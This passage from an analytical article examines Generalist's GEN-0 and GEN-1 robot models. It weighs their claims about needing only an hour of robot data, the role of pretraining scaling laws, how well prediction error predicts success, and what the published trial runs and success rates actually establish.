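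The four minutes of robot recordings came after human recordings of the same job. Castellanos didn't give a separate figure for tape, but every job had at least two hours of human recordings, so they were at least 30 times as long as the robot recordings. The robot may also have worked for much longer than four minutes. If only one attempt in four was perfect, collecting 50 perfect ones would have taken 200 attempts and about 16 minutes, plus the time to set up each attempt.

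"Up to ten times in a row" describes the best run, which makes it a weak measure of reliability. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time will complete ten attempts without a failure about once in every nine tries:

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

Anyone who watched such a robot for an afternoon would probably see it succeed ten times in a row. The tape case does show that people can record a short job, have the model try it on a robot, and then use a few minutes of robot data to get a policy that works at least some of the time. Knowing how the policy performed before those four minutes would be more informative, because the robot data could have added anything from a little, if the policy could already tape three times in a row, to nearly everything, if it couldn't tape at all.

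The screwdriver was the first tool the team worked on, and at first the model failed with it. Castellanos decided that she hadn't trained the model for long enough, so she ran more gradient steps. She says the resulting policy worked really well, and she didn't mention adding any new recordings.

The number of steps is a separate choice because the computer can go through the same recordings many times. If a robot records 100 movements a second, an hour contains 360,000 of them. With 256 in each batch, one pass through the hour takes about 1,400 steps, and 20,000 steps make about 14 passes. In its announcement of GEN-1.5, Generalist says that earlier robot models could take tens of thousands of steps to learn a new task, and sometimes far more. GEN-1.5 can learn some short tasks in ten steps or fewer, but Generalist hasn't said how many steps GEN-1 needs. Extra steps need only computing time,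 so they are usually the easiest thing to try when a policy fails, but they can't teach the model anything that the recordings leave out.

Castellanos was describing jobs that the team had chosen to show. Her account is first-hand and unusually specific, and it is more believable because it includes a failure. It is good evidence that GEN-1 can learn to use a tool from these amounts of data, but estimating how often it succeeds would require a list of every tool the team tried, including any it gave up on. Her figures also don't establish the minimum data each job needed. Nobody appears to have tested whether GEN-1 could learn to use the peeler from one hour of recordings instead of two, and the job that took 80 hours of data might have worked with 20.

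The April results have the same gap. Generalist admits that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* asks whether the share that did was closer to 99%, 50% or 20%. An hour of robot data would change how factories use robots if it were enough for nine jobs in ten, but if it were enough for only one in five, customers would have to test their own jobs to find out, and most would be disappointed.

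### How much a new tool changes the model

Generalist also examined the model's internals to see how much each tool had changed them. Its July post on robot hands covers end effectors from five-fingered hands to spatulas, box cutters and tongs, with about 9,000 variations in the training data.

The measurement compares the weights before and after fine-tuning. If $W_0$ is the pretrained model and $W_{\mathrm{ft}}$ the same model once it has learned to use a tool, then Generalist defines the "task update" as

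$$\Delta W = W_{\mathrm{ft}} - W_0$$

It reports the size of this update as a relative parameter norm, which normally means

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert W_0 \rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Across the tools, the result ranged from 2.5% to 11.4%. A figure of 11.4% does not mean that about a ninth of the weights changed and the rest stayed the same. Every weight may have moved slightly.

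Generalist takes the size of the change as a sign of how new a tool is to the model. The power screwdriver changed GEN-1 more than the tongs did, which makes sense because tongs open and close much like the standard gripper, while a power screwdriver spins. The company also compared parts of the network and found that a whisk changed the sensor-processing weights far more than a peeler did. Generalist attributes this to the whisk's thin wires, which are hard to see, and proposes recording more thin tools so that the next model will already have trained on them. If this works, it would be a practical way to decide what to record next. The company could test it by adding the thin tools and checking whether the model then needs less data to learn the whisk or succeeds with it more often.

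Using weight changes this way is a problem because longer training generally moves the weights further. Castellanos trained the screwdriver policy for longer after it failed, so part of its larger change may come from the extra training. Generalist hasn't said whether the models in its comparison had the same number of steps. Ten steps changed GEN-1.5 by less than 0.15%. That is a different model and the tasks were simpler, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the amount of training strongly affects the size of the change. Generalist also doesn't report success rates alongside the weight changes, so readers can't check whether tools that changed the model more were harder for the robot to use.

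In one demonstration, someone replaced the robot's hand in the middle of a task. The same model kept running, and the robot found a different way to reach the goal with the new tool. Generalist attributes this to training on data from several kinds of hands. If the right movement depends on which hand is attached, the model can lower its error only by using visual information about the hand. Unlike short fine-tuning, this saves robot time by covering several tools with one set of weights, so nobody has to load a new policy after each change. The demonstration probably doesn't show that GEN-1 can use a completely unfamiliar tool with no data, because Generalist doesn't say that the replacement was missing from the training data. It also doesn't report how many swaps failed.

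### A two-hour repair and a robot at a trade show

Sometimes a policy does nearly all of a job but fails at one moment. Barry told Automated about a robot that had to push a hose into a foam pad. The original recordings hadn't captured the job quite right, and the robot needed one extra action. He spent about two hours repeating that action and trained a model overnight, and the next day the robot did it. He calls this "programming via data collection".

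The two hours Barry recorded to add one missing action are twice the advertised one hour of robot data. But he didn't say whether he recorded them with a wearable device or on a robot. If he used a device, which seems more likely from his description, the two hours are human recordings and the fix needed no robot data. He also gave no success rate, and didn't say whether the rest of the job worked as well as before, which matters because training a network on one part of a job can make it worse at other parts.

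The trade-show demonstration involved the other part of adaptation, adjusting to a new robot. Universal Robots, a large maker of robot arms, asked Generalist to run GEN-0 at its booth at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. The robot, a new combination of Universal Robots arms on a mobile base, did not yet exist when Generalist agreed about a month before the show. The task was to pack a box with tight-fitting parts without crumpling the paper and cardboard.

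Generalist's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo* gives the timeline for the demo. Two days after the robot arrived in Boston, it was doing the job there. The company then shipped it to its California office, where it packed its first box within a day. Engineers had three full working days to prepare it for the show. At the conference, they unpacked it and switched it on without collecting any data in the hall. It ran whenever the exhibition was open.

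Barry told Automated that a task learned in one of the company's two offices also works in the other without new data. Changes of room and lighting therefore seem to add little to the amount of robot data needed, which fits UMI's findings on recording data in varied places. Adapting to new robot arms took days at most, including setting up the robot.

Generalist doesn't say how many hours of training data the demonstration used, whether from people or from the robot. The company had a month's notice, and people can record a job before the robot exists, so it could have collected all the human data it wanted while it waited for delivery. The two days in Boston would then have been only the last part of the work. Generalist also says the robot performed identically at the show and in its offices, but it doesn't say how well. On a similar phone-packing job, the November version of GEN-0 succeeded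 62% of the time. The model at the show had improved since then, but a robot can run all day at a booth and still fail occasionally if someone is there to pick up dropped boxes.

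## What more pretraining data does to prediction error

Much of Generalist's evidence that pretraining reduces the need for task-specific data comes from error curves it published for GEN-0 in November 2025. The curves plot next-action prediction error against model size and the amount of pretraining data. The GEN-1 announcement has no such curves, so readers have to infer the effect of GEN-1's extra pretraining data from the GEN-0 results.

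### Measuring error without a robot

Generalist calculates next-action prediction error by averaging the squared distance between the predicted movement, $\hat{a}$, and the recorded one, $a^\star$, over recordings kept out of training. This takes little computation. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, scored a small policy on more than 13,000 camera frames in about three minutes on one computer. Ten attempts on a robot arm, with someone resetting the objects each time, gave a success rate uncertain by about 15 percentage points. A company can therefore compare dozens of models by prediction error much faster than by robot trials.

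### Larger models kept improving

Generalist trained versions of GEN-0 with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and tracked their error, without fine-tuning, on a long task that it had left out of pretraining. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at first and then stopped, although its training continued. The 6-billion-parameter model kept improving, and the 7-billion-parameter model did better still.

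Generalist compares the small model's stall to *ossification*, a term from *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI study of language models. The study used the term for a slightly different effect. When there was plenty of data for the final task, its smallest models did better without pretraining, as if pretraining had made their weights too stiff to adapt well. Generalist didn't compare its small model with one that had no pretraining, so its result may simply mean that a small network has too little capacity to keep improving.

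The company also describes a "phase transition" in how much data its models can use, and the notes to a podcast interview with Florence, Turn the Lens' *Pete Florence* (2026), put an "intelligence threshold" at 7 billion parameters. Three model sizes are too few to establish either claim. The change could come anywhere between 1 and 6 billion parameters, or there may be no threshold, only a gradual increase. It is still fairly safe to conclude that half a million hours of recordings would be largely wasted on a model that is too small. Laboratories that tried more data with small models may have wrongly concluded that it didn't help.

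### More data lowered the error on all 16 sets of tasks

In another experiment, Generalist took models it had pretrained on different amounts of its data and post-trained each one on 16 sets of tasks at once. The tasks included building with Lego, packing fast food and open-ended jobs in which the object could be anything. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16 sets.

This is good evidence that pretraining had a lasting effect, because the post-training data was the same each time and came from different people and places. Broad data could easily have helped with some jobs and hindered others, but that didn't happen. Generalist doesn't say whether the models trained for the same number of steps, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. In Generalist's blind robot tests, success rates also rose with the amount of pretraining data.

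The errors fell regularly enough for Generalist to fit a power law:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$L$ is the prediction error on a task after post-training, and $D$ is the amount of pretraining data, which Generalist counts in action trajectories rather than hours. The constant $D_c$ is the amount of data at which the formula would give an error of 1. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the error falls, and doubling the data multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$, however much data there was to begin with. The law applies to one task with a fixed amount of post-training, so each task has its own constants.

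Generalist's example task is sorting, untangling, buttoning and hanging clothes. The company used the curve to predict the error with a billion trajectories, but its text doesn't give the exponent, the number an outsider would need most.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that $\alpha$ is 0.1, and that trajectories stayed the same average length as the dataset grew from 270,000 to 500,000 hours. Then

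$$\frac{L(500{,}000)}{L(270{,}000)} = \left(\frac{270{,}000}{500{,}000}\right)^{0.1} \approx 0.94$$

Nearly doubling the data would cut the error by about 6%. Halving the error would take $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as much data. With an exponent of 0.3, nearly doubling the data would cut the error by 17%.

An exponent of 0.1 is at least plausible. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) fits a power law to how far a robot's score falls short of perfect. That shortfall dropped from 0.53 with 100,000 pretraining demonstrations to 0.42 with a million, which gives an exponent of about 0.1. But robot scores and prediction errors are different quantities, so their exponents may differ.

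Extrapolating the curve is also risky. The formula falls towards zero as data increases, but real prediction error must level off above zero, because people fold the same box in slightly different ways and no model can know exactly how the next person will do it. The constants may also have changed between GEN-0 and GEN-1. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports that such constants depend heavily on the task, the architecture and the way a model divides its data into tokens. Generalist says that GEN-1's pretraining uses computing power more efficiently than GEN-0's, so GEN-1 probably follows a different curve.

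The newest evidence is a plot showing that GEN-1.5's prediction error was still falling after eight months of pretraining. Generalist says it can't yet see where the improvement will level off. The company changed the model's design several times during those months, so the plot doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of better engineering.

### Whether a small drop in error could produce 99% success

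Average success rose from 64% with GEN-0 to 99% with GEN-1, so failures fell from 36 in a hundred attempts to one. Errors have many chances to cause a failure during a long task, so the effect of a 6% drop in prediction error could add up, even though the drop looks far too small to explain this change.

A job might have 50 delicate steps, all of which have to go right. If the robot completes the job 64% of the time, it fails at each step about 0.9% of the time, because $0.991^{50} \approx 0.64$. To complete the job 99% of the time, it can fail at each step only 0.02% of the time, or about 44 times less often. If a 6% drop in prediction error made each step 6% less likely to fail, the success rate would rise from 64% to 66%.

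The failure rate could fall faster than the error does. A phone slides into its case as long as the gripper is within a certain distance of the right position, and larger misses are rare. If the misses follow a bell curve, narrowing the curve slightly cuts these larger misses by a greater percentage than it cuts the error. In the same 50-step job, cutting the squared error by 6% would then raise the success rate to about 70%. Reaching 99% would require roughly halving the squared error. For the extra 230,000 hours of data alone to do that, $\alpha$ would have to be about 1.1, more than ten times the illustrative value.

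These calculations treat each step separately, but a robot's errors build on one another. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied policies that give one definite movement for each situation and change smoothly from one situation to the next. They proved that on some problems, such a policy's error during a run exceeds its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the expert is equally simple and the physical system settles down by itself after a disturbance.

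Exponential growth makes small errors dangerous, but it doesn't make small improvements powerful. Suppose a robot's distance from the right path grows by 5% with every movement. If it starts with a 6% smaller error, it reaches the same distance only slightly more than one movement later:

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.94)}{\ln 1.05} \approx 1.3$$

It helps much more if the policy can notice that it is off course and return. Simchowitz and colleagues found that policies can avoid the worst case if they choose several movements at a time or sample from a varied range of movements. Plain behaviour cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path. Half a million hours of recordings might supply some of that spread, because they include people fumbling, missing and grasping again. If so, the extra data could have improved GEN-1's recoveries a lot while barely changing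 its average error, because recoveries take up little of a normal recording.

I think the extra data probably accounts for a modest part of the rise from 64% to 99%, and the new training methods, reinforcement learning and other changes account for most of it. I would revise that estimate if the exponent were large or if the extra data strongly affected recoveries. Generalist could check by pretraining GEN-1 on only 270,000 hours and keeping everything else the same.

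### What "one hour is enough" means as a formula

Hernandez and colleagues developed a way to measure the benefit of pretraining in units of task data. They pretrained language models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and calculated how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same error without pretraining. They call this amount the *effective data transferred*, $D_T$. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and $D_T$ was about 1,000 times that amount.

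They found that a simple formula fits the results:

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,a}\,N^{\,b}$$

$D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $k$, $a$ and $b$ are constants found by experiment. For transfer from English to Python, $a$ was 0.18 and $b$ was 0.38, so ten times as much Python multiplied the contribution from pretraining by only 1.5. Pretraining contributed most, relative to the fine-tuning data, when there was little fine-tuning data. The formula holds only when the fine-tuning data is at most a tenth of what the model could usefully learn from. One hour of robot data may well be in that range, so the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw with plentiful data is unlikely to be a problem for GEN-1.

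The same idea gives the one-hour claim a precise meaning. Let $T_{99}$ be the hours of robot data that an identical model, with no pretraining, would need to succeed 99% of the time at a certain job. One hour is enough if

$$1 + D_T(1\text{ hour}) \ge T_{99}$$

If a model with no pretraining would need 1,000 hours of robot data, pretraining must be worth at least 999 hours. If it would need only three, the one-hour result is much weaker evidence of what pretraining contributes. Both models would also need the same human recordings of the job and the same reinforcement learning, or $D_T$ would include their effects too.

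Generalist hasn't published $T_{99}$ for any task. It reports that GEN-0 without pretraining averaged a 19% success rate, but a single data point doesn't show how quickly success would have risen with more task data. It also hasn't published GEN-1's success rate with less than an hour of robot data. As an easy first step, Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on 1% and 10% of the data already collected, which for GEN-1 would be 36 seconds and six minutes.

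Their formula can't predict what more pretraining data would do, because they pretrained on the same amount of text throughout. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds this. With $p$ for the amount of pretraining data and $f$ for the amount of fine-tuning data, its formula is

$$L(p, f) = \left(A\,p^{-a} + G\right) f^{-b} + E$$

where $A$, $a$ and $b$ are again constants found by experiment. $E$ is the error that no amount of data can remove. $G$ is the *transfer gap*, which stands for what pretraining can't teach about the final task however long it continues. To find how much fine-tuning data a model needs to reach some target error $L^\star$, solve for $f$:

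$$f = \left(\frac{A\,p^{-a} + G}{L^\star - E}\right)^{1/b}$$

As the pretraining data grows, $A\,p^{-a}$ shrinks towards zero and only $G$ remains above the line. If $G$ is zero, the hour of robot data required can keep shrinking as more human recordings are added. If $G$ is large, the requirement reaches a minimum that further human recordings can't lower. Nobody has measured $G$ for robots trained this way. It may be well above zero for GEN-1, because recordings of people don't include a robot's motors and delays. In that case, data from other robots could reduce it.

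Generalist's published power law holds the amount of post-training data fixed, so it can't be used to work out how much post-training data "we can buy with more pretraining data", as Generalist says it can. Working that out would mean pretraining models on perhaps three amounts of data, post-training each on three amounts of robot data, and testing all nine resulting models on robots. Generalist already has the pretrained models.

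### Eight mixtures of pretraining data

Generalist also tested which recordings are worth collecting. It pretrained models on eight datasets from three partner companies, fine-tuned them on ten sets of long tasks, and grouped the results into dexterity, practical applications and generalization. People record specific tasks in Class 1 data and do whatever they like in Class 3 data. Class 2 is everything in between. The table gives the dexterity results, multiplied by 1,000. Lower prediction error is better.

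| Pretraining data | Prediction error | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Partner A, Class 1 | 3.077 | 2.006 |
| Partner A, Class 2 | 3.062 | 1.887 |
| Partner A, Class 3 | 3.057 | 1.983 |
| Partner A, Classes 2 and 3 | 3.160 | 1.841 |
| Partner B, Class 1 | 3.027 | 1.893 |
| Partner B, Class 2, objects | 3.144 | 1.847 |
| Partner B, Class 2, skills | 3.020 | 1.826 |
| Partner C, Class 3 | 3.062 | 1.921 |

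The worst dexterity error is 4.6% above the best, and the gaps in the other two groups are slightly smaller. If errors fall slowly with more data, for example with an exponent of 0.1, closing the 4.6% gap would take about 57% more recordings, so choosing the right partner and instructions could save months of collection.

Generalist concludes that quality and diversity matter more than volume. The table doesn't really show this, because the company doesn't give the size of each dataset. It also doesn't report repeated training runs, so some of the differences in the table could be chance. When Cowling trained the same small policy several times on the same demonstrations, changing only the random starting point, its error varied by 4 to 7%. The error of a second kind of policy varied by only about 1%, and GEN-0 may be just as stable. Oddly, combining Partner A's Class 2 and Class 3 data gave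 a higher error than either class alone, and Generalist doesn't explain why.

The last column measures something that prediction error misses. A policy that averages two ways of starting a box and reaches for the middle may have a fairly low squared error, because it is never very far from the recorded movement. The average error can be higher for one that reaches left or right equally often, even if it works every time.

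*Reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or reverse KL, takes the variety of a policy's movements into account. Generalist draws $M$ movements $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_M$ from the policy for the same moment and places a bell curve around each one, and another around the recorded movement. With the company's choice of bell curves, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{a}_m - a^\star\rVert^2 + \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{a}_m - \hat{a}_j\rVert^2}\right)\right]$$

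The squared distance raises the score when the policy's movements are far from the recorded one. The logarithm is zero if the policy always makes the same movement and becomes negative as its movements spread out, which lowers the score. So a model can get a low reverse KL by staying close to the recording or by varying its movements. A high prediction error with a low reverse KL suggests that the model varies its movements, which is why Generalist thinks such models may suit reinforcement learning.

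*CogWAM* (2026), a paper on a different robot model, reports that prediction error stopped improving after 20,000 training steps while reverse KL kept falling. This suggests that the movements sampled from the policy were still becoming more concentrated around the demonstrated one.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that variety helps later training. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) started a simulated robot many times from the same position and measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts succeeded. This is the ordinary success rate when $k = 1$, and for large $k$ it measures how many starting positions the policy can handle at all. As pretraining continued, the ordinary success rate kept rising or levelled off, while the large-$k$ rate peaked and then fell. The policy became more reliable in easy situations but lost its occasional successes in hard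 ones.

The researchers then compared earlier and later versions of the same policy with similar success rates. The earlier version, which could handle more starting positions, improved more with both reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning on fixed demonstrations. This complicates Generalist's suggestion that models with low error suit fine-tuning and varied ones suit reinforcement learning, since variety helped with both. It also means that picking the pretrained model with the lowest error, or even the best success rate, can be a mistake if more training will follow.

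### How well prediction error predicts success

Several recent studies have compared prediction error with robot performance, and the results are mixed. The most encouraging for Generalist is NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which pretrained a model on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of video of people's hands and then fine-tuned it on robot tasks. As the pretraining data increased, prediction error on unseen human recordings fell steadily, and the robot's average task-completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71.

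Their formula for the error is $L = 0.024 - 0.003\ln D$. They say $D$ is in hours, but the error would then be negative at 20,000 hours, so $D$ is presumably in thousands of hours. In that case, the error fell by about 37% while the completion score more than doubled. A moderate drop in error can evidently accompany a large gain on the robot, although the score gives partial credit and the gain took 20 times as much data. GEN-1 had less than twice as much data as GEN-0. *EgoStudy (2026)* and *UniWAM (2026)* also report that success rose as error fell.

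The relationship is much weaker across policies that differ in other ways. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 policies in simulation and found a rank correlation of −0.61 between error and success rate, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with a higher success rate and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was −1 among policies that differed only in how long they had trained, but +0.90 among those that differed only in how much of the training data they had used. In that second group, policies with higher errors generally succeeded more often, and choosing the one with the lowest error would have lowered the success rate by nine percentage points.

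Huang and colleagues think this happens because most of a recording has little effect on whether the task succeeds. When a robot moves a bottle, it has to grip the neck precisely but can carry the bottle along many different paths. The carrying takes longer and varies more, so it accounts for most of the average error. The researchers had an AI model pick out the moments that decide whether the task succeeds, such as grasping and inserting, and measured the error only there. They also allowed for small differences in timing. The overall correlation improved to −0.87, and the correlation for the amount of training data changed from +0.90 to −0.70.

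Cowling's study tested policies on a real robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Four kinds of policy, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, made 930 attempts. Within each kind, policies with lower errors tended to succeed more often. But the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, and among policies trained on the same demonstrations it did not predict success. Across kinds, the ranking by error was almost the reverse of the ranking by success. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, though its error was low partly because Cowling measured it over a shorter stretch of future movement, which is easier to predict.

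The model failed mainly because the arm never moved, which happened in 96% of its attempts. The recordings began with a pause while the demonstrator got ready, so holding still at the start was the correct prediction and gave a low error. But a robot that starts from rest and keeps holding still never begins the task. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 5% to 49%, while the measured error got slightly worse.

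GEN-0's curves avoid the worst of these problems because they compare versions of one model that differ mainly in their pretraining data, as Zheng and colleagues did. The curves are good evidence that the recordings taught the model something useful for new tasks, but much weaker evidence about how often GEN-1 should succeed. Generalist could improve on them without a robot by recalculating the errors for only the moments when a gripper grasps, inserts or lets go.

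## Robot trials of success rate, endurance and speed

Generalist published robot trials of GEN-0 in November 2025 and of GEN-1 in April 2026. The 99% success rates come from the GEN-1 trials, but the GEN-0 trials were the better experiment because the models they compared differed mainly in how much pretraining they had.

### GEN-0 with more or less pretraining

For the November trials, Generalist fine-tuned copies of GEN-0 that had different amounts of pretraining and ran them on robots in blind A/B evaluations. In such evaluations, the person running the test normally switches between two policies without knowing which is which. Blinding matters because someone has to set up the cardboard before each attempt and often judge whether the result is good enough, and could easily favour one policy in both tasks if they hoped it would win.

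Among models with 5.6 hours of task-specific data, more pretraining led to a higher average success rate. The best models used all the pretraining data and all the task-specific data (more than 550 hours), and their success rates peaked at 99% in certain cases.

GEN-0 could therefore already reach 99% on some tasks, given enough examples. The new result in April was that GEN-1 reached 99% with about one hour of robot data. The reduction in data is hard to calculate because GEN-1's hour excludes recordings of people, and the 550 hours may include them.

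These trials are the most direct evidence that pretraining on human recordings makes a robot succeed more often, but they are much less useful for estimating its success rate. Generalist plots the averages with their standard errors but doesn't say how many attempts each model made. The peak rates also tend to overstate performance, since the highest of many measured rates is usually partly due to luck. The company also doesn't say how many tasks shared the 5.6 hours. If they were the same 16 sets of tasks that it used for its error curves, each set had about 21 minutes.

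### Three jobs at 99%

In April, Generalist compared three models on three jobs: the pretrained GEN-0 and GEN-1, and a version of GEN-0 with no pretraining, which learned only from recordings of the job.

| Job | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

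The averages in the company's headline claim come from these three jobs:

$$\frac{2+13+42}{3} = 19 \qquad\qquad \frac{50+81+62}{3} \approx 64$$

The 64% is the average for GEN-0 alone, though the announcement attributes it to "previous models", which could sound like the whole field. Generalist compares GEN-1's speed with a competitor's but gives no competitor's success rate on any of these jobs.

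Pretraining raised the success rate on all three tasks, by 68 percentage points on boxes, 48 on vacuums and 20 on phones. Generalist doesn't explain the differences. Pretraining may have helped least with phones because packing a phone varies less from one attempt to the next, so the recordings of that task already cover most of what the robot encounters.

The company doesn't give the number of attempts here either, but if the percentages are rounded to whole numbers, they imply a minimum. One success in 40 attempts is 2.5%, so a score of 2% requires at least 41 attempts. A score of 99% with at least one failure requires at least 67. Even 100 attempts would leave some doubt about the true success rate, because a policy that succeeds 97% of the time has about a 15% chance of failing exactly once.

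The gaps between GEN-0 and GEN-1 are much too large to be luck in tests of that size. The 20-point gap on phones between the two versions of GEN-0 is less clearly a real difference. Two equally good policies would differ by that much about one time in four if each made only 20 attempts, and less than one time in a hundred if each made 100.

### Separating pretraining from everything else

The first two columns nearly isolate the effect of pretraining, if both versions of GEN-0 had the same recordings of the job and the same amount of fine-tuning. Generalist calls its comparisons with GEN-0 "apples-to-apples" but doesn't list what it kept the same.

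The 19% average is also a weak baseline. A network with billions of weights is poorly suited to learning from a small set of examples without pretraining, and an engineer without broad data would probably pick a smaller model. UMI's sweater-folding policy succeeded 70% of the time with no broad training beyond a pretrained image network. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a laboratory without half a million hours of recordings could do better than 19%.

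Comparing GEN-0 with GEN-1 doesn't isolate the effect of any one change, because Generalist added reinforcement learning and other new methods at the same time as the extra data. Generalist also says GEN-1 is more accurately called a system than a model, because components outside the network are critical to its performance.

The trials did not test GEN-1 without pretraining. If the new methods alone could bring an untrained network to a 90% success rate, the half a million hours of pretraining data would matter much less than they seem to, while a rate of only 25% would make the case for pretraining very strong.

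The result would probably differ by job, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. In 100 practice attempts at servicing vacuums, the pretrained GEN-0 would succeed about 50 times, but without pretraining it would succeed only about twice, which is too few to learn much from. In 100 attempts at packing phones, it would succeed 42 times without pretraining, which might be enough for practice to close much of the gap. Pretraining and practice therefore probably strengthen each other, and if so, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

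At the GTC trade show, Generalist demonstrated an improved GEN-0 that combined the original model's pretraining with some later advances. Its success rate at packing phones would help show how much of the rise from 62% to 99% came from GEN-1's larger dataset. If that rate were 90%, for example, most of the rise would have had other causes. But Generalist gave no success rate for the demonstration.

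Physical Intelligence has published this kind of stage-by-stage comparison for its own model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). It measured the model after pretraining, after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and after practice on the robot with corrections from people. The practice stage roughly halved failures on the hardest tasks. Halving GEN-0's failures at packing phones would leave 19 per hundred attempts, whereas GEN-1 failed once per hundred.

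But practice may do more for a narrow job. In another test, the researchers had the robot fold a single orange T-shirt that always started flat on the table, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. The policy often failed at first. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts each, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. GEN-1's jobs also repeat one procedure, so the T-shirt test may be the closer comparison. If so, reinforcement learning could account for a large part of GEN-1's gain, although 1,200 attempts would take far longer than an hour.

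### Six long runs

Generalist also filmed GEN-1 doing six jobs repeatedly without human intervention. Three are in the table above. The other three were folding T-shirts, packing blocks and sorting car parts into kits, and the company gives no comparison with GEN-0 for these.

If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. A policy with 99% success will therefore fold 200 boxes without a failure only about 13% of the time:

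$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

The same formula works in reverse. Given an unbroken run of $n$, the lowest success rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For a run of 100 successes without a failure, the 95% lower bound on the policy's success rate is 97.0%. A policy with a lower success rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing such a run.

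| Job | Unbroken run | Chance of the run at 99% success | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 42% | 96.6% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 37% | 97.0% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 13% | 98.5% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 13% | 98.5% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | About 1 in 70 million | 99.8% |
| Sorting car parts into kits | More than an hour | Number of kits not published | – |

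Only the run with blocks is long enough to establish a success rate above 99% by itself. The runs with boxes and vacuums come close, and the other two are compatible with rates of around 97%.

The bounds hold only if Generalist would have shown each run regardless of its result, which there is some reason to doubt. If the true success rates for phones, boxes and vacuums were all 99%, the chance of completing all three runs without a failure on the first try would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 1 in 150. So either GEN-1 succeeds more than 99% of the time at these jobs, or the company filmed more runs than it showed.

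The second explanation, that the company picked the best stretch, would be ordinary for a product announcement, but it changes the statistics a lot. Suppose a robot folds 1,000 boxes. The chance that the record includes at least 200 successes in a row is about four in five if the success rate is 99%, and about one in four if it is 98%. A selected run of 200 is therefore fairly weak evidence that the rate is 99% and not 98%. Selection is a much less likely explanation for the run with blocks, because a policy with a 99% success rate would almost never produce 1,800 successes in a row, even in a very long trial.

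A robot can work without human intervention and still fail at some attempts. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a robot controlled by the $\pi^*_{0.6}$ model assembling and labelling 59 boxes in a chocolate factory, shown without interruption. A run of 59 boxes with no failures would give a lower bound of 95% on the success rate. But in the formal tests by Amin and colleagues, the same model succeeded only about 90% of the time at folding and at labelling, and at that rate it would complete 59 boxes without a failure about once in 500 tries.

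The likely explanation is how failure was defined. In the tests, the robot had 600 seconds to finish each box, and most failures came from running out of time. In a factory video, a robot can take eleven minutes and refold a flap without that counting as a failure. Generalist hasn't published a time limit or quality standard for its runs or its 99% figures, so it's unclear whether a crookedly folded T-shirt counted as a success.

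The counts for different jobs are hard to compare. Moving a block is a short action, while folding a box involves picking up and creasing several flaps. If each box needs ten such actions, folding 200 boxes takes 2,000 of them and would be at least as demanding as moving 1,800 blocks.

The attempts in one run aren't fully independent, because they share a robot, a room and probably a single batch of cardboard. If the next batch is slightly stiffer, the policy may fail several times in an hour, even after folding 200 boxes without a failure the day before. The bound of 98.5% applies to conditions like those in the video. Folding 20 boxes on each of ten days, with cardboard from different batches, would be better evidence of how the robot would perform for a customer.

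### Folding and packing almost three times as fast

GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and $\pi_0$, an older Physical Intelligence model, each took roughly 34. It packed a phone into a case in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0, which implies that GEN-0 took about 43. Generalist compares speeds only for these two tasks, and it doesn't say whether 12.1 seconds is an average or the best time.

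A policy can't speed up a task simply by playing its movements back faster. When a gripper pushes cardboard slowly, the cardboard stops when the gripper does, but at higher speed it keeps moving and friction behaves differently. The camera images also blur, and the model has less time to compute each movement. Behaviour cloning further limits speed because it copies the pace of the demonstrations.

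Reinforcement learning can remove the second limit if its reward favours speed. Amin and colleagues used a very simple one. With $T$ as the last step of an attempt, the reward at step $t$ is

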